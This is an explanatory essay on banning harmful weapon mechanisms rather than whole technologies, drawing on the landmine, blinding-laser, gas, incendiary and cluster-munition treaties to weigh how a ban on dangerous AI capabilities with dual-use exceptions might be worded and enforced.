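# Banning hazardous AI capabilities by the harm they cause, and the problem of dual-use exceptions

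## What it means to ban a way of causing harm

Governments sometimes forbid one way of causing harm but leave the technology behind it legal. Under a 1995 protocol, for example, armies may use lasers for many purposes, but not laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A technology's *harm mechanism* is the particular way it injures or damages, and a *mechanism-based ban* forbids a harm mechanism while leaving the technology legal for other uses. Campaigners and researchers now want similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI), including those who back international "red lines" that no AI system should cross. They want to stop AI systems from helping people make chemical weapons while keeping the systems that help chemists. Older weapons treaties are an obvious place to look for a method, though they have had failures as well as successes.

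### Four things a rule can forbid

Suppose a town council has trouble with loudspeakers in a public park. It could ban loudspeakers, which a warden could easily enforce by looking for them, but that would also end the summer concert. The council could instead ban a harm mechanism by forbidding anyone to damage another person's hearing with sound. It could ban an effect above a threshold by setting a limit of 90 decibels at the park fence, and the concert could go ahead a little more quietly. Or it could ban a purpose by forbidding people to play sound in order to drive others out of the park. The same loudspeaker at the same volume would then be legal at the concert but illegal when someone used it to drive away people sleeping on the benches.

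Only the ban on loudspeakers necessarily rules out the concert. The council can write an exception for concerts, but then it has to define a concert. The other rules allow loudspeakers but are harder to enforce, because someone has to show how an injury happened, agree on where to measure the sound, or establish what the operator intended.

Treaty drafters often mix these approaches. The United Nations' Mine Ban Treaty (1997) bans an object outright, but defines it by its design, covering only mines designed to explode when a person touches them or comes near. A ban can also depend on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the example of riot-control gas, which police may use on rioting civilians but soldiers may not use on enemy combatants.

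### Dual use

A technology is *dual use* if it has both harmful applications, often military, and legitimate ones, often civilian. For example, many states renounce expanding bullets in war under an 1899 declaration, but police forces use them because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article that grew out of the same report, use this example to show that a weapon can turn out less objectionable than the people who banned it expected.

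Dual use is an old problem. Between 1868 and 1936 the European powers signed a series of agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. None of these agreements was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine, but several still failed. According to Lamberth and Scharre, they failed because the rules did not fit how the weapons were used in combat, not because submarines were hard to define or because civilian engines had to be restricted. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before it sank a merchant ship. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

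Arms control can also restrict a weapon at different stages. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions leave the technology accessible but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Other agreements cap the number of weapons, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear arms, or govern only what armies do in battle. Dual use causes the most trouble for efforts to stop a technology from spreading, because everyone with a civilian need has a fair claim to it.

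### The parts of a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The 22 articles of the Mine Ban Treaty contain nearly all the parts that matter for a ban.

The Mine Ban Treaty opens by committing each member "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Covering all these acts is useful, and perhaps deliberate, because a ban on use alone would let an army keep a stockpile ready. Members must also destroy the mines they already have.

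The definition determines what the prohibition covers. An anti-vehicle mine stays legal even if it carries an anti-handling device, which sets it off when somebody tampers with it. In Scharre and Lamberth's reading, the drafters wanted the stigma that comes with an absolute ban, so they put the complicated exceptions that states insisted on into the definition.

A *permitted purpose* is a use that the treaty expressly leaves legal. For example, members may keep some mines to develop and teach methods of detecting, clearing and destroying them. The treaty limits these to "the minimum number absolutely necessary" but gives no figure.

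*Verification* means checking that members comply. Every member sends the United Nations a report within 180 days of joining and updates it each year, listing the types and quantities of mines it holds, including those it keeps for training. A member that doubts another's compliance can demand an explanation within 28 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the members can vote to send up to nine experts on 72 hours' notice. The experts may stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven days at any one site, and the host may shield sensitive equipment from them. The treaty has no routine inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

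The remaining parts concern who is bound, and from when. *Signature* usually does not bind a state. It shows a willingness to continue with the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, and the signatory must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to be bound through *ratification*, and the interval between signing and ratifying gives it time to get approval and pass laws at home. A state that never signed can join by *accession*, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

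A *reservation* is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of some of its terms for itself. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), states may make reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The convention lets a state accept just part of a treaty, one form of *partial ratification*, only if the treaty allows it or the other states agree. The Mine Ban Treaty permits no reservations, so a state must accept all of it or stay out.

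*Entry into force* is the date on which a treaty's obligations begin. The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, and for each state that joins later it takes effect on the first day of the sixth month after the state deposits its papers. Lebanon deposited its papers on 1 May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), so the treaty takes effect there on 1 November. States that do not consent have no obligations under the treaty. There are 35 such states, including China, Russia and the United States, according to *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), an AFP report on the French financial site Boursorama.

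The Mine Ban Treaty's "never under any circumstances" applies to a state only while it remains a member. A member may withdraw by giving notice and a full explanation. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, or when the war ends if the state is fighting one at that point. Five European states left in 2025 and 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and 162 countries remain bound.

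### Capability, model and use

People who talk about banning some kind of AI may mean banning a model, a capability or a use. An *AI model* is a very large set of numbers, produced by training and stored in files, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. An *AI capability* is something an AI system can do when somebody prompts it well and gives it suitable tools, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. A *use* is an occasion on which someone gets the system to do a particular thing. If a pharmacist and a poisoner both ask the same model how toxic a compound is, they make two uses of one capability.

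A rule against a model is an object ban, so it also removes everything else the model can do. A rule against a use spares the model but applies only once somebody has begun the forbidden act, which may be too late if that act is starting an epidemic. A rule against a capability is appealing because it falls between these, but capabilities can't be counted like stored objects. A tester has to get the model to display a capability, and failing to do so doesn't show that the capability is absent. A model that lacks a forbidden capability at release may also acquire it later, after somebody else modifies it. Lamberth and Scharre note that people can fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further for a special task, without repeating the expensive original training.

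The harder difficulty is that a model acquires useful and dangerous abilities together. A general-purpose model learns from a wide range of text and code, and developers do not add its skills one at a time. An explanation of how nerve signals work helps a student of anaesthesia, and would also help someone interested in nerve agents. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing it and breaking in. Lamberth and Scharre call the most capable models "inherently dual use" and say the ability to help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks is embedded in them by default. They add that such abilities can emerge in a large model without anyone designing them. A developer may make the model refuse dangerous requests or try to train the knowledge away, but the model has no separate weapons component to remove.

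### Whether such a ban can work

The sceptical case, as Scharre and Lamberth summarise it, is that AI is a general-purpose enabling technology, more like electricity than a landmine, and comes mostly from civilian companies and laboratories. If so, restraint would have little effect unless a great many actors agreed to it, and they would struggle to define what was forbidden. Armies may also be unwilling to agree. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who studied earlier weapons agreements, both treat effectiveness as arguably the strongest influence on whether states will restrict a weapon, and many armies expect AI to be very effective.

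Lamberth and Scharre accept much of this. They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable and compare it to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". Unlike the sceptics, they think states could ban particular applications of AI, just as states that would never have renounced industrial chemistry renounced bullets designed to explode inside the body.

Whether they succeed would depend first on what the two authors call desirability, the military value of a weapon weighed against its perceived horribleness. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet nearly all states have given up chemical weapons and not nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are worth more to those who have them. Success would also depend on feasibility, which requires a clear line, armies able to keep to it, some way to check compliance, and a small enough number of states whose consent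 is essential. Even a clear line can be crossed by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities, until German crews strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London.

Lamberth and Scharre argue that an arms control agreement can be worth having even if some states cheat or it eventually fails, because an agreement that partly works can still spare civilians and make a crisis less dangerous. They consider the Chemical Weapons Convention worthwhile even though some states have violated it, and they say the same of the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, which lasted for some years before it collapsed.

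Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. This is a problem for a ban on an AI capability with exceptions for medicine, security research and defence, which looks much more like the second kind of rule. They describe one way around this, putting the complications into the definition of what is banned, as the drafters of the landmine ban did. But they think this suits weapons that already exist, because nobody can predict the details of a new technology well enough to write such a detailed definition. For new technologies, they advise writing the rule around what a weapon is for and leaving out technical details, as the drafters of the laser protocol did. That advice is hard to apply to an AI model that its developers built for no particular purpose.

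The analogy with industrial technology is also weaker for AI because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, whereas an army could not copy a submarine. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and image generator DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months, and that outsiders leaked Meta's model LLaMA despite the company's limits on access. They see more promise in controlling the thousands of specialised chips that developers need to train a leading model, though running a finished model takes far less hardware. They also argue that states keep agreements mainly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind. That fear would not restrain a private person who has downloaded a model and wants to poison a reservoir, so the record of treaties between armies may be a poor guide for some AI capabilities.

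So the general dispute settles little, and most of the disagreement is about particulars. Can anyone word a ban so that it covers a dangerous AI capability, and still covers it after the technology changes? Which legitimate uses should stay legal, and who decides whether a given user has one? How would an outsider tell lawful work from unlawful work when both run on the same machines? How useful is a ban if the states or companies with the most advanced systems join only in part, stay out, or leave when they feel threatened?

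## Blinding laser weapons: a ban that turns on design

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is probably the clearest success among mechanism-based bans. Its four short articles let armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and shoot down aircraft. The protocol applies a *design test*, under which a weapon's legality depends much more on what its makers designed it to do than on what it can do. A ban on every laser able to blind would have covered much ordinary military equipment.

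The protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states attach a separate protocol for each type of weapon. A state can accept some protocols and not others.

### How the ban came about

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again with Switzerland in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in such weapons objected, while most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting the victims of war, and took part in the later negotiations.

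Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists, soldiers and lawyers. At one meeting, the experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because states that opposed a ban kept saying that a soldier was better off blind than dead. The experts never agreed whether blinding by laser was already illegal under the general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but most wanted a specific treaty.

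The US Army's senior lawyer, Hugh Overholt, had decided in 1988 that such weapons were legal (ICRC, *United States, Memorandum of Law*, 1988). He argued that shell fragments and bullets also blind people, and often kill them, so a laser injury was more humane. He also thought a ban would make the law contradict itself, because an army could lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank while aiming a laser at the tank, but could not aim the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

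When states agreed in 1993 to hold a conference to review the CCW, they wanted to discuss landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for a new protocol. The ICRC sent out an eight-page brochure whose cover showed a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban, and the United States was the only country that openly opposed it. Arkin reports that the US delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

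That spring, blinding lasers began to look like a real prospect. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main applications. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. In July, fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry.

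On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for the first LCMS units, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996). The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations to ban them. His deputy undersecretary for policy, Jan Lodal, explained that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS on 5 October, while its delegates in Vienna were settling the text of the protocol.

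The Vienna conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995 but failed to agree on landmines, its main business. The protocol needed the consent of 20 states to enter into force. Hungary became the twentieth in February 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the protocol took effect on 30 July that year.

### The text, phrase by phrase

Article 1 of the CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind, whether as their "sole combat function" or as one of several. Doswald-Beck recounts that delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans took it to include a weapon with blinding as one function among others, the French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". The ICRC argued that a ban shouldn't depend on an ambiguous word that would also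 be hard to translate, and persuaded the delegates to add the wording about combat functions, which made the American meaning explicit. On the French reading, a manufacturer could have made a blinding weapon legal by adding another function. Norinco's leaflet already advertised its device for use against electronic sensors as well as eyes.

The protocol doesn't define "combat function", but the natural meaning is the job a weapon is meant to do in battle. Nobody in Vienna suggested listing technical characteristics such as wavelength or power. The ban therefore doesn't go out of date when lasers improve, but someone has to establish what the designers intended, and Peters points out that laser weapons have similar physical properties to lasers used for other military tasks. The Pentagon maintained in July 1995 that the LCMS was designed to find and destroy enemy optical equipment. According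 to the Army's own figures, given in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), it could burn out a human retina at 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Human Rights Watch and Peters both wanted to classify lasers by function, so that a weapon whose job in practice was to attack sight would count as a blinding weapon whatever its makers called it.

If a ban on an AI capability were worded like Article 1, it would not apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, no matter how much the model helped someone make a nerve agent, because nobody had designed it for that purpose.

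Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a loss of vision that is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. It also sets a threshold of visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale with both eyes open, which means that a person can't see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. John Marshall, a specialist on laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, told delegates that this was the wrong measurement. Snellen charts measure blur, which suits cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell when someone had broken the rule, and one said that its weapons designers needed a number too. Because the threshold applies to both eyes together, a soldier who loses the sight of one eye to a laser but sees well with the other is not permanently blind under the protocol.

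**"Unenhanced vision"** means the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Binoculars and telescopic gunsights count as enhancement, so Article 1 does not protect people looking through them. These people are most at risk because the lenses concentrate the beam. The phrase came from Perry's announcement, and Human Rights Watch suspected at the time that the Pentagon had chosen it to protect the LCMS.

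**The duty of precaution.** Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people when they use any laser system. The earlier, stronger draft would have forbidden blinding people with laser beams as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who blinded someone by accident with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers becoming victims. The compromise puts the duty on the state and does not directly address a soldier who deliberately shines a rangefinder in someone's face. Doswald-Beck reads Article 2 as ruling out any order to do so.

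Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers. On one of the last evenings of negotiation, delegates added that legitimate use includes using lasers against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck thinks some states demanded the addition in exchange for agreeing to Article 2.

The gaps in the protocol listed by the Federation of American Scientists include development, stockpiling, declarations of existing stocks, inspections and sanctions. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The chairman agreed that such a ban would require intrusive inspections. Austria did secure a ban on transfers by arguing that a member might otherwise supply a blinding weapon to a state that had not joined and would be free to use it. Austria also proposed, with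 India's support, that members consult each other about compliance disputes, but the proposal was dropped for lack of time. A member can therefore design, build and stockpile blinding lasers without breaking the protocol, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits all of this for mines.

The protocol doesn't specify which conflicts it covers. Delegates had agreed that it should apply in civil wars as well as wars between states, but they planned to borrow the wording from the landmine text, which they then failed to agree on. Some governments addressed the gap in their own declarations. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Greece and Ireland declared that they would observe at all times any provisions that could apply in peacetime.

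### Four lasers put through the tests

The first example is a tank's laser rangefinder, which times a laser pulse to measure the distance to a target. Peters notes that the one on the American M1 Abrams works at 1,064 nanometres, within the band of wavelengths that pass through the front of the eye and do the worst damage to the retina. It can blind people, but its makers designed it to measure distance, so Article 1 does not apply. If it blinds an infantryman standing beside the target, Article 3 excuses that. Article 2 still requires the army to train its crews and take other practical measures, which some delegates said could include switching to eye-safe rangefinders.

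A dazzler is meant to overwhelm someone's sight briefly, for example to stop a driver who is approaching a checkpoint too fast. Although it is aimed at the eyes, it is lawful because it is designed to cause only temporary blindness. But a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, as Doswald-Beck points out. Some experts doubted in 1995 that anyone could build a dazzler without that risk. Later dazzlers are designed to manage it by measuring the distance to the person and lowering the power to match. A dazzler without such a control could still comply with Article 1 if its makers intended only a temporary effect, but an army that issued it would find it hard to claim that it had taken all feasible precautions.

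A laser attack on a gunsight is the hard case, and its legality depends on the type of sight. If the gunner watches a screen fed by a camera, the beam destroys the camera without reaching anyone's eye, so the attack is lawful. Older sights are telescopes, so the beam passes through the glass without damaging it and burns the gunner's retina. Arkin concludes that this is legal under the letter of the protocol, because it protects only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck and Peters answer that the blinding is deliberate and direct, so Article 3's exception for incidental blinding does not apply.

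They seem right about Article 3, but losing its excuse matters only if the weapon or its use violates Article 1 or 2, and both refer only to unenhanced vision. To condemn the weapon, a lawyer would probably have to show that it was also designed to blind the naked eye. That may be possible, since Doswald-Beck reports that the technical literature often described such "anti-sensor" lasers as useful against people too.

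Finally, a high-energy laser that burns through a drone is lawful because it is designed to destroy aircraft. Reflections from its beam can still injure eyes nearby, so the duty of precaution applies, and Article 3 exempts any accidental blinding that still occurs. More strangely, the protocol does not cover lasers designed to burn people to death. Only the general rules of war apply to them, including the rule against unnecessary suffering. The US Navy put a $40 million laser on the USS *Ponce* for use against aircraft and small boats, and an admiral said that to honour the law the Navy would not use it directly to kill people. *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, a commentary in Just Security, points out that the law did not require this promise.

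### The record

By March 2025 the protocol had 111 parties and the CCW itself had 128, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a table kept by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

Lasers may have blinded soldiers before states banned blinding laser weapons. Supporters of the ban nonetheless often describe these as the first weapon since the exploding bullets of 1868 that states outlawed before anyone used it. The ICRC said nearly the same when it announced the protocol's entry into force, in a statement preserved in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). There are claims that Soviet-built lasers blinded Chinese soldiers in the war between China and Vietnam in the 1970s, and Argentine pilots reported that British ships dazzled them with lasers in the Falklands in 1982. The largest allegation is in a 1997 CIA document, quoted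 on LaserPointerSafety's page *Laser blinding weapons*, which counts over 4,000 Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers in the Iran-Iraq War. The CIA took the number as a sign that Iraq had used some of its lasers specifically to cause casualties. It is unclear how many of those soldiers lost their sight permanently, or how many injuries came from ordinary rangefinders.

The ICRC told reporters about an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), the soldier was holding a rangefinder to his left eye when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly went blind. Because he was looking through an optical instrument, Article 1 might not have protected him even if it had been in force. It is safer to say only that states banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them in large numbers.

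Less than three weeks after the ban was adopted, W. Hays Parks, the Army lawyer who had prepared the 1988 opinion, made the first attempt to interpret it narrowly. He wrote in a memorandum that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. According to Peters, this view held that the protocol was aimed only at mass blinding. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans complained that this would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected the interpretation in May 1996. He added that although the protocol allowed research and production, the Pentagon would not spend money on weapons it could not use.

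Armies have continued to buy dazzlers. American forces used them in Iraq, and the US Air Force developed a model called PHaSR. In 2018 a manufacturer announced that the Marine Corps would buy 1,653 of another model, which automatically lowers its power when something comes close to the beam.

Twenty years after the protocol's adoption, Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no signatory had ever violated it and no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. If the CIA was right about Iraq, the second claim is too strong. The first is plausible as far as use is concerned, because use leaves eye injuries that doctors can examine. Nobody can rule out secret stocks, which the protocol does not forbid. LaserPointerSafety said in 2018 that it did not know the status of weapons intended to blind.

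### Why it held

In 2015 states were discussing a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum for the delegates, offered the laser protocol as a model. It says that fear of proliferation helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers. Experts had warned that the weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals, so rich armies would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most.

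The memorandum also addresses the worry about dual use. Before agreeing to the protocol, the European Union, Japan and the United States asked for assurances that it would not restrict legitimate lasers, and it did not. Armies went on developing laser-guided weapons, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight. On this narrower point the precedent seems sound, at least where negotiators can define the banned weapon without including useful related technology.

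Crootof replied within weeks that the precedent was a poor one. She had combined her findings on earlier weapons bans with those of Sean Watts. Their list of conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed has twelve entries:

- The weapon is ineffective.
- Armies have other means of achieving a similar objective.
- It resembles familiar weapons, and people understand its uses and effects.
- States have regulated it, or something similar, before.
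- It is unlikely to disrupt society or the balance between armies.
- No state has yet integrated it into its armed forces.
- It causes excessive injury or suffering, given the medical care of the time.
- It is indiscriminate by nature.
- It is notorious enough to stir up the public and campaign groups.
- Enough states are committed to regulating it.
- The ban is clear and narrow.
- Outsiders can identify violations.

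Crootof argues that many of these factors favoured the laser ban. States knew exactly what they were giving up, they kept all their other military lasers, and dazzlers could often serve the same purpose. For autonomous weapons, she finds only one of the twelve factors clearly present, the public campaign. Autonomous weapons have uses that nothing else can fill, some are already in service, and there is no agreement on which ones a ban should cover.

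The list is a tally of factors, and blinding lasers don't have all of them. They are not indiscriminate, and Doswald-Beck says this made the campaign harder, since many officials could see why civilians needed protection but not why soldiers did. Violations other than open use are also nearly impossible to detect.

Human Rights Watch anticipated part of the objection. In its memorandum, it concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concludes that a ban is therefore more urgent. Crootof replies that this ignores how a weapon's potential to transform warfare affects states' willingness to give it up. Her argument is stronger, because that potential gives armies more reason to refuse a ban even as it gives campaigners more reason to want one.

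The organisation's 1995 research also supports her. After many interviews with people in the American laser programmes, the organisation reported that the weapons had very limited military value. They needed a clear line of sight, and they added little to an arsenal that already had long-range guided missiles. Peters adds that an operator might not be able to tell whether the beam had hit anyone.

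But low military value can't be the whole explanation. The United States had spent more than $400 million on tactical laser weapons by some estimates, and its army had signed a production contract for one of them. The Pentagon asked what the weapon was for only after pressure from Congress, the press and campaigners, and it then found no good answer. Campaigners for another ban could hope to force a similar review, but they couldn't expect the same result for a weapon that armies believe they need.

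The ban is open to an objection even if it works perfectly, because it lets an army kill a soldier with a laser but not use one designed to blind him. Crootof calls this distinction "morally bizarre", although she thinks her list of conditions explains it. Supporters of the ban answer that the choice between blinding and killing is mostly a false one. Rifles and similar weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, according to Peters, and half of all wounded soldiers are back on duty within fifty days, whereas a blinded soldier never returns. Human Rights Watch adds that armies wanted these lasers to make killing easier, since blinded soldiers would probably then come under fire.

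The Just Security commentary objects to the ICRC's claim that blind people are virtually unable to work or live independently. It calls the claim insulting and outdated, and argues that a law condemning one particular technology can become obsolete as medicine advances. The argument is stronger against the ICRC's brochure than against the protocol, because Article 4 counts blindness as permanent only if there is "no prospect of recovery". If surgeons learn to repair a burned retina, a laser designed to cause only that injury will fall outside the ban without an amendment.

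## Other wordings and the gaps they left: gas, fire, cluster bombs and weather

How much a design test covers can depend on a single word. The laser drafters argued over "specifically" until the text made clear that a second function would not exempt a blinding weapon. Earlier rules on gas and fire used looser wording, and armies exploited the gaps. Two other treaties depend less on what a weapon's designers intended. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions lists physical features, and the 1977 convention on environmental warfare applies according to the damage caused.

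### Gas and the "sole object" of a shell

At The Hague in 1899, states promised in the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the ICRC, not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The word "sole" sensibly exempted ordinary high-explosive shells, which give off poisonous fumes when they burst and which no army would have given up. But it also left armies free to use a shell that spread gas and did something else as well, and the word "projectiles" left out every other way of delivering gas.

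Germany used both gaps. In October 1914, at Neuve-Chapelle, its gunners fired shells containing ordinary shrapnel balls packed in an irritant powder. The powder was so weak that the troops under fire didn't notice it. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Germany's defenders argued, correctly on the declaration's wording, that a cylinder is not a projectile.

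Better wording might not have stopped the attack. Separate Hague rules already forbade poison in war, and a legal note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the declaration as one application of an older customary ban. So Germany had an excuse under the declaration's narrow wording, but it still broke the general rule against poison. Britain also released chlorine, at Loos that September. By 1916 both sides were firing shells that held little except gas, which the declaration plainly covered. The declaration also stopped binding its members once a state outside it joined the war, as the United States did in 1917.

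The 1925 Geneva Protocol dropped both limits. It bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so a state can no longer avoid the ban by changing the container. Italy still used mustard gas in Ethiopia ten years later, but it had to defend this as a reprisal because there was no technical excuse under the new wording.

### Fire and "primarily designed"

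Public anger at American napalm in Vietnam led to a 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which, like the laser protocol, is part of the CCW. Its first article, in the Human Rights Library's text, covers munitions "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". It excludes munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as smoke shells, flares and tracer bullets, and those that add fire to blast or fragments. Fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel to create a blast, also fall outside the protocol, according to Norwegian People's Aid (2024), and proposals to regulate them have failed.

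White phosphorus is the best-known weapon in the gap. It ignites in air, burns at about 815°C and produces dense white smoke for roughly seven minutes, according to *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Armies fire it to hide their troops, light up a battlefield or mark a target. Calling the fire incidental is odd, since the burning makes the smoke, but the munitions were designed to produce smoke or light. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't apply either, because armies use these munitions for their ability to burn, not their toxicity.

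White phosphorus causes the same injuries whatever the weapon's designers intended. In 2009, American doctors in Afghanistan put an oxygen mask on an eight-year-old girl without knowing that she still had white phosphorus on her face and in her throat. The oxygen reignited it and the mask melted.

The gunner's purpose also does not change a shell's legal category. Armies have used white phosphorus to drive people out of fortifications and into gunfire, but a shell designed to produce smoke still counts as a smoke shell under the protocol when used this way.

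Human Rights Watch and IHRC confirmed that Israeli forces fired at least two white phosphorus shells over homes in the Lebanese town of Yohmor on 3 March 2026. Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at TU Delft, verified 22 further incidents in southern Lebanon between March and May. He has recorded 286 bursts there since October 2023, although Human Rights Watch has not independently checked those from 2023 and 2024. When similar reports appeared in late 2023, the Israeli military said that its white phosphorus shells were for smokescreens and that the law did not define them as incendiary weapons.

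That reply addresses only the charge under the protocol. The general law of war still forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Human Rights Watch argues that bursting white phosphorus over a populated area is always indiscriminate, because a single shell scatters burning pieces across a circle 125 to 250 metres wide. Such an attack isn't made lawful by the gap, but the accuser has to argue about the circumstances of each attack, when a rule on the weapon itself could have settled the matter.

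A better definition would not close the whole gap, because the protocol is also more lenient about weapons launched from the ground, as the shells fired over Yohmor were. It forbids armies to drop incendiary weapons from the air on any military target within a concentration of civilians, but it lets artillery fire them at such a target if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the army takes all feasible precautions.

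Some states wanted to include white phosphorus from the start, and at a 1974 meeting of experts they pointed out how deeply it burns. The campaign to amend the protocol began in 2010, after Israel used white phosphorus extensively in Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Strengthening humanitarian protections* (2011) proposed defining an incendiary weapon by its effects, and warned that the exclusion for "incidental" fire could excuse even substantial burning. Panama later asked for a definition based on what a weapon does to people, whatever its purpose. Under an effects test, drafters would have to decide how much burning is too much, since tracer bullets and most explosives also burn people.

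The talks never got that far, because CCW meetings decide by consensus. Governments put the protocol on the agenda in 2017 and 2018, and then Russia blocked its renewal. Human Rights Watch's *Incendiary weapons recent developments and use* (2023) records that Ireland proposed only informal consultations in 2021, which Cuba and Russia rejected. Russia blocked the idea again the next year. A group of states complained in a working paper for the UN (2024) that consensus exists to protect vital national interests, not to veto discussion. In November 2026 a few countries blocked another request for dedicated talks, according to Anadolu Agency's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law* (2026).

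The protocol's core has done better. Large-scale incendiary air raids like those on Dresden and Tokyo have not occurred in recent years, and the International Human Rights Clinic's *Incendiary Weapons Need For Stronger Law and a New Forum* (2025) credits public outrage and changes in the law. Precision weapons probably helped too, by giving air forces less reason to burn a city. Smaller attacks continue. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting* (2024) reports air-dropped incendiary weapons in Ukraine, where both sides have also used drones to deliver them.

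### Cluster munitions and a list of features

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans any conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms", along with the submunitions. It leaves out munitions that dispense flares, smoke or radar decoys, those that produce electrical or electronic effects, and those designed only for air defence.

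The more interesting exemption is for weapons built "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". To qualify, a munition must have all five of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
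- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The limit on numbers keeps a munition from covering a field with explosives. The minimum weight rules out the small grenades that older shells carried by the dozen and leaves room for sensors. A submunition designed to detect a single tank is also less likely to explode among whatever else is below. If it finds no target, it should destroy itself, and if that fails, an essential part, such as the battery, runs down permanently so that it cannot fire.

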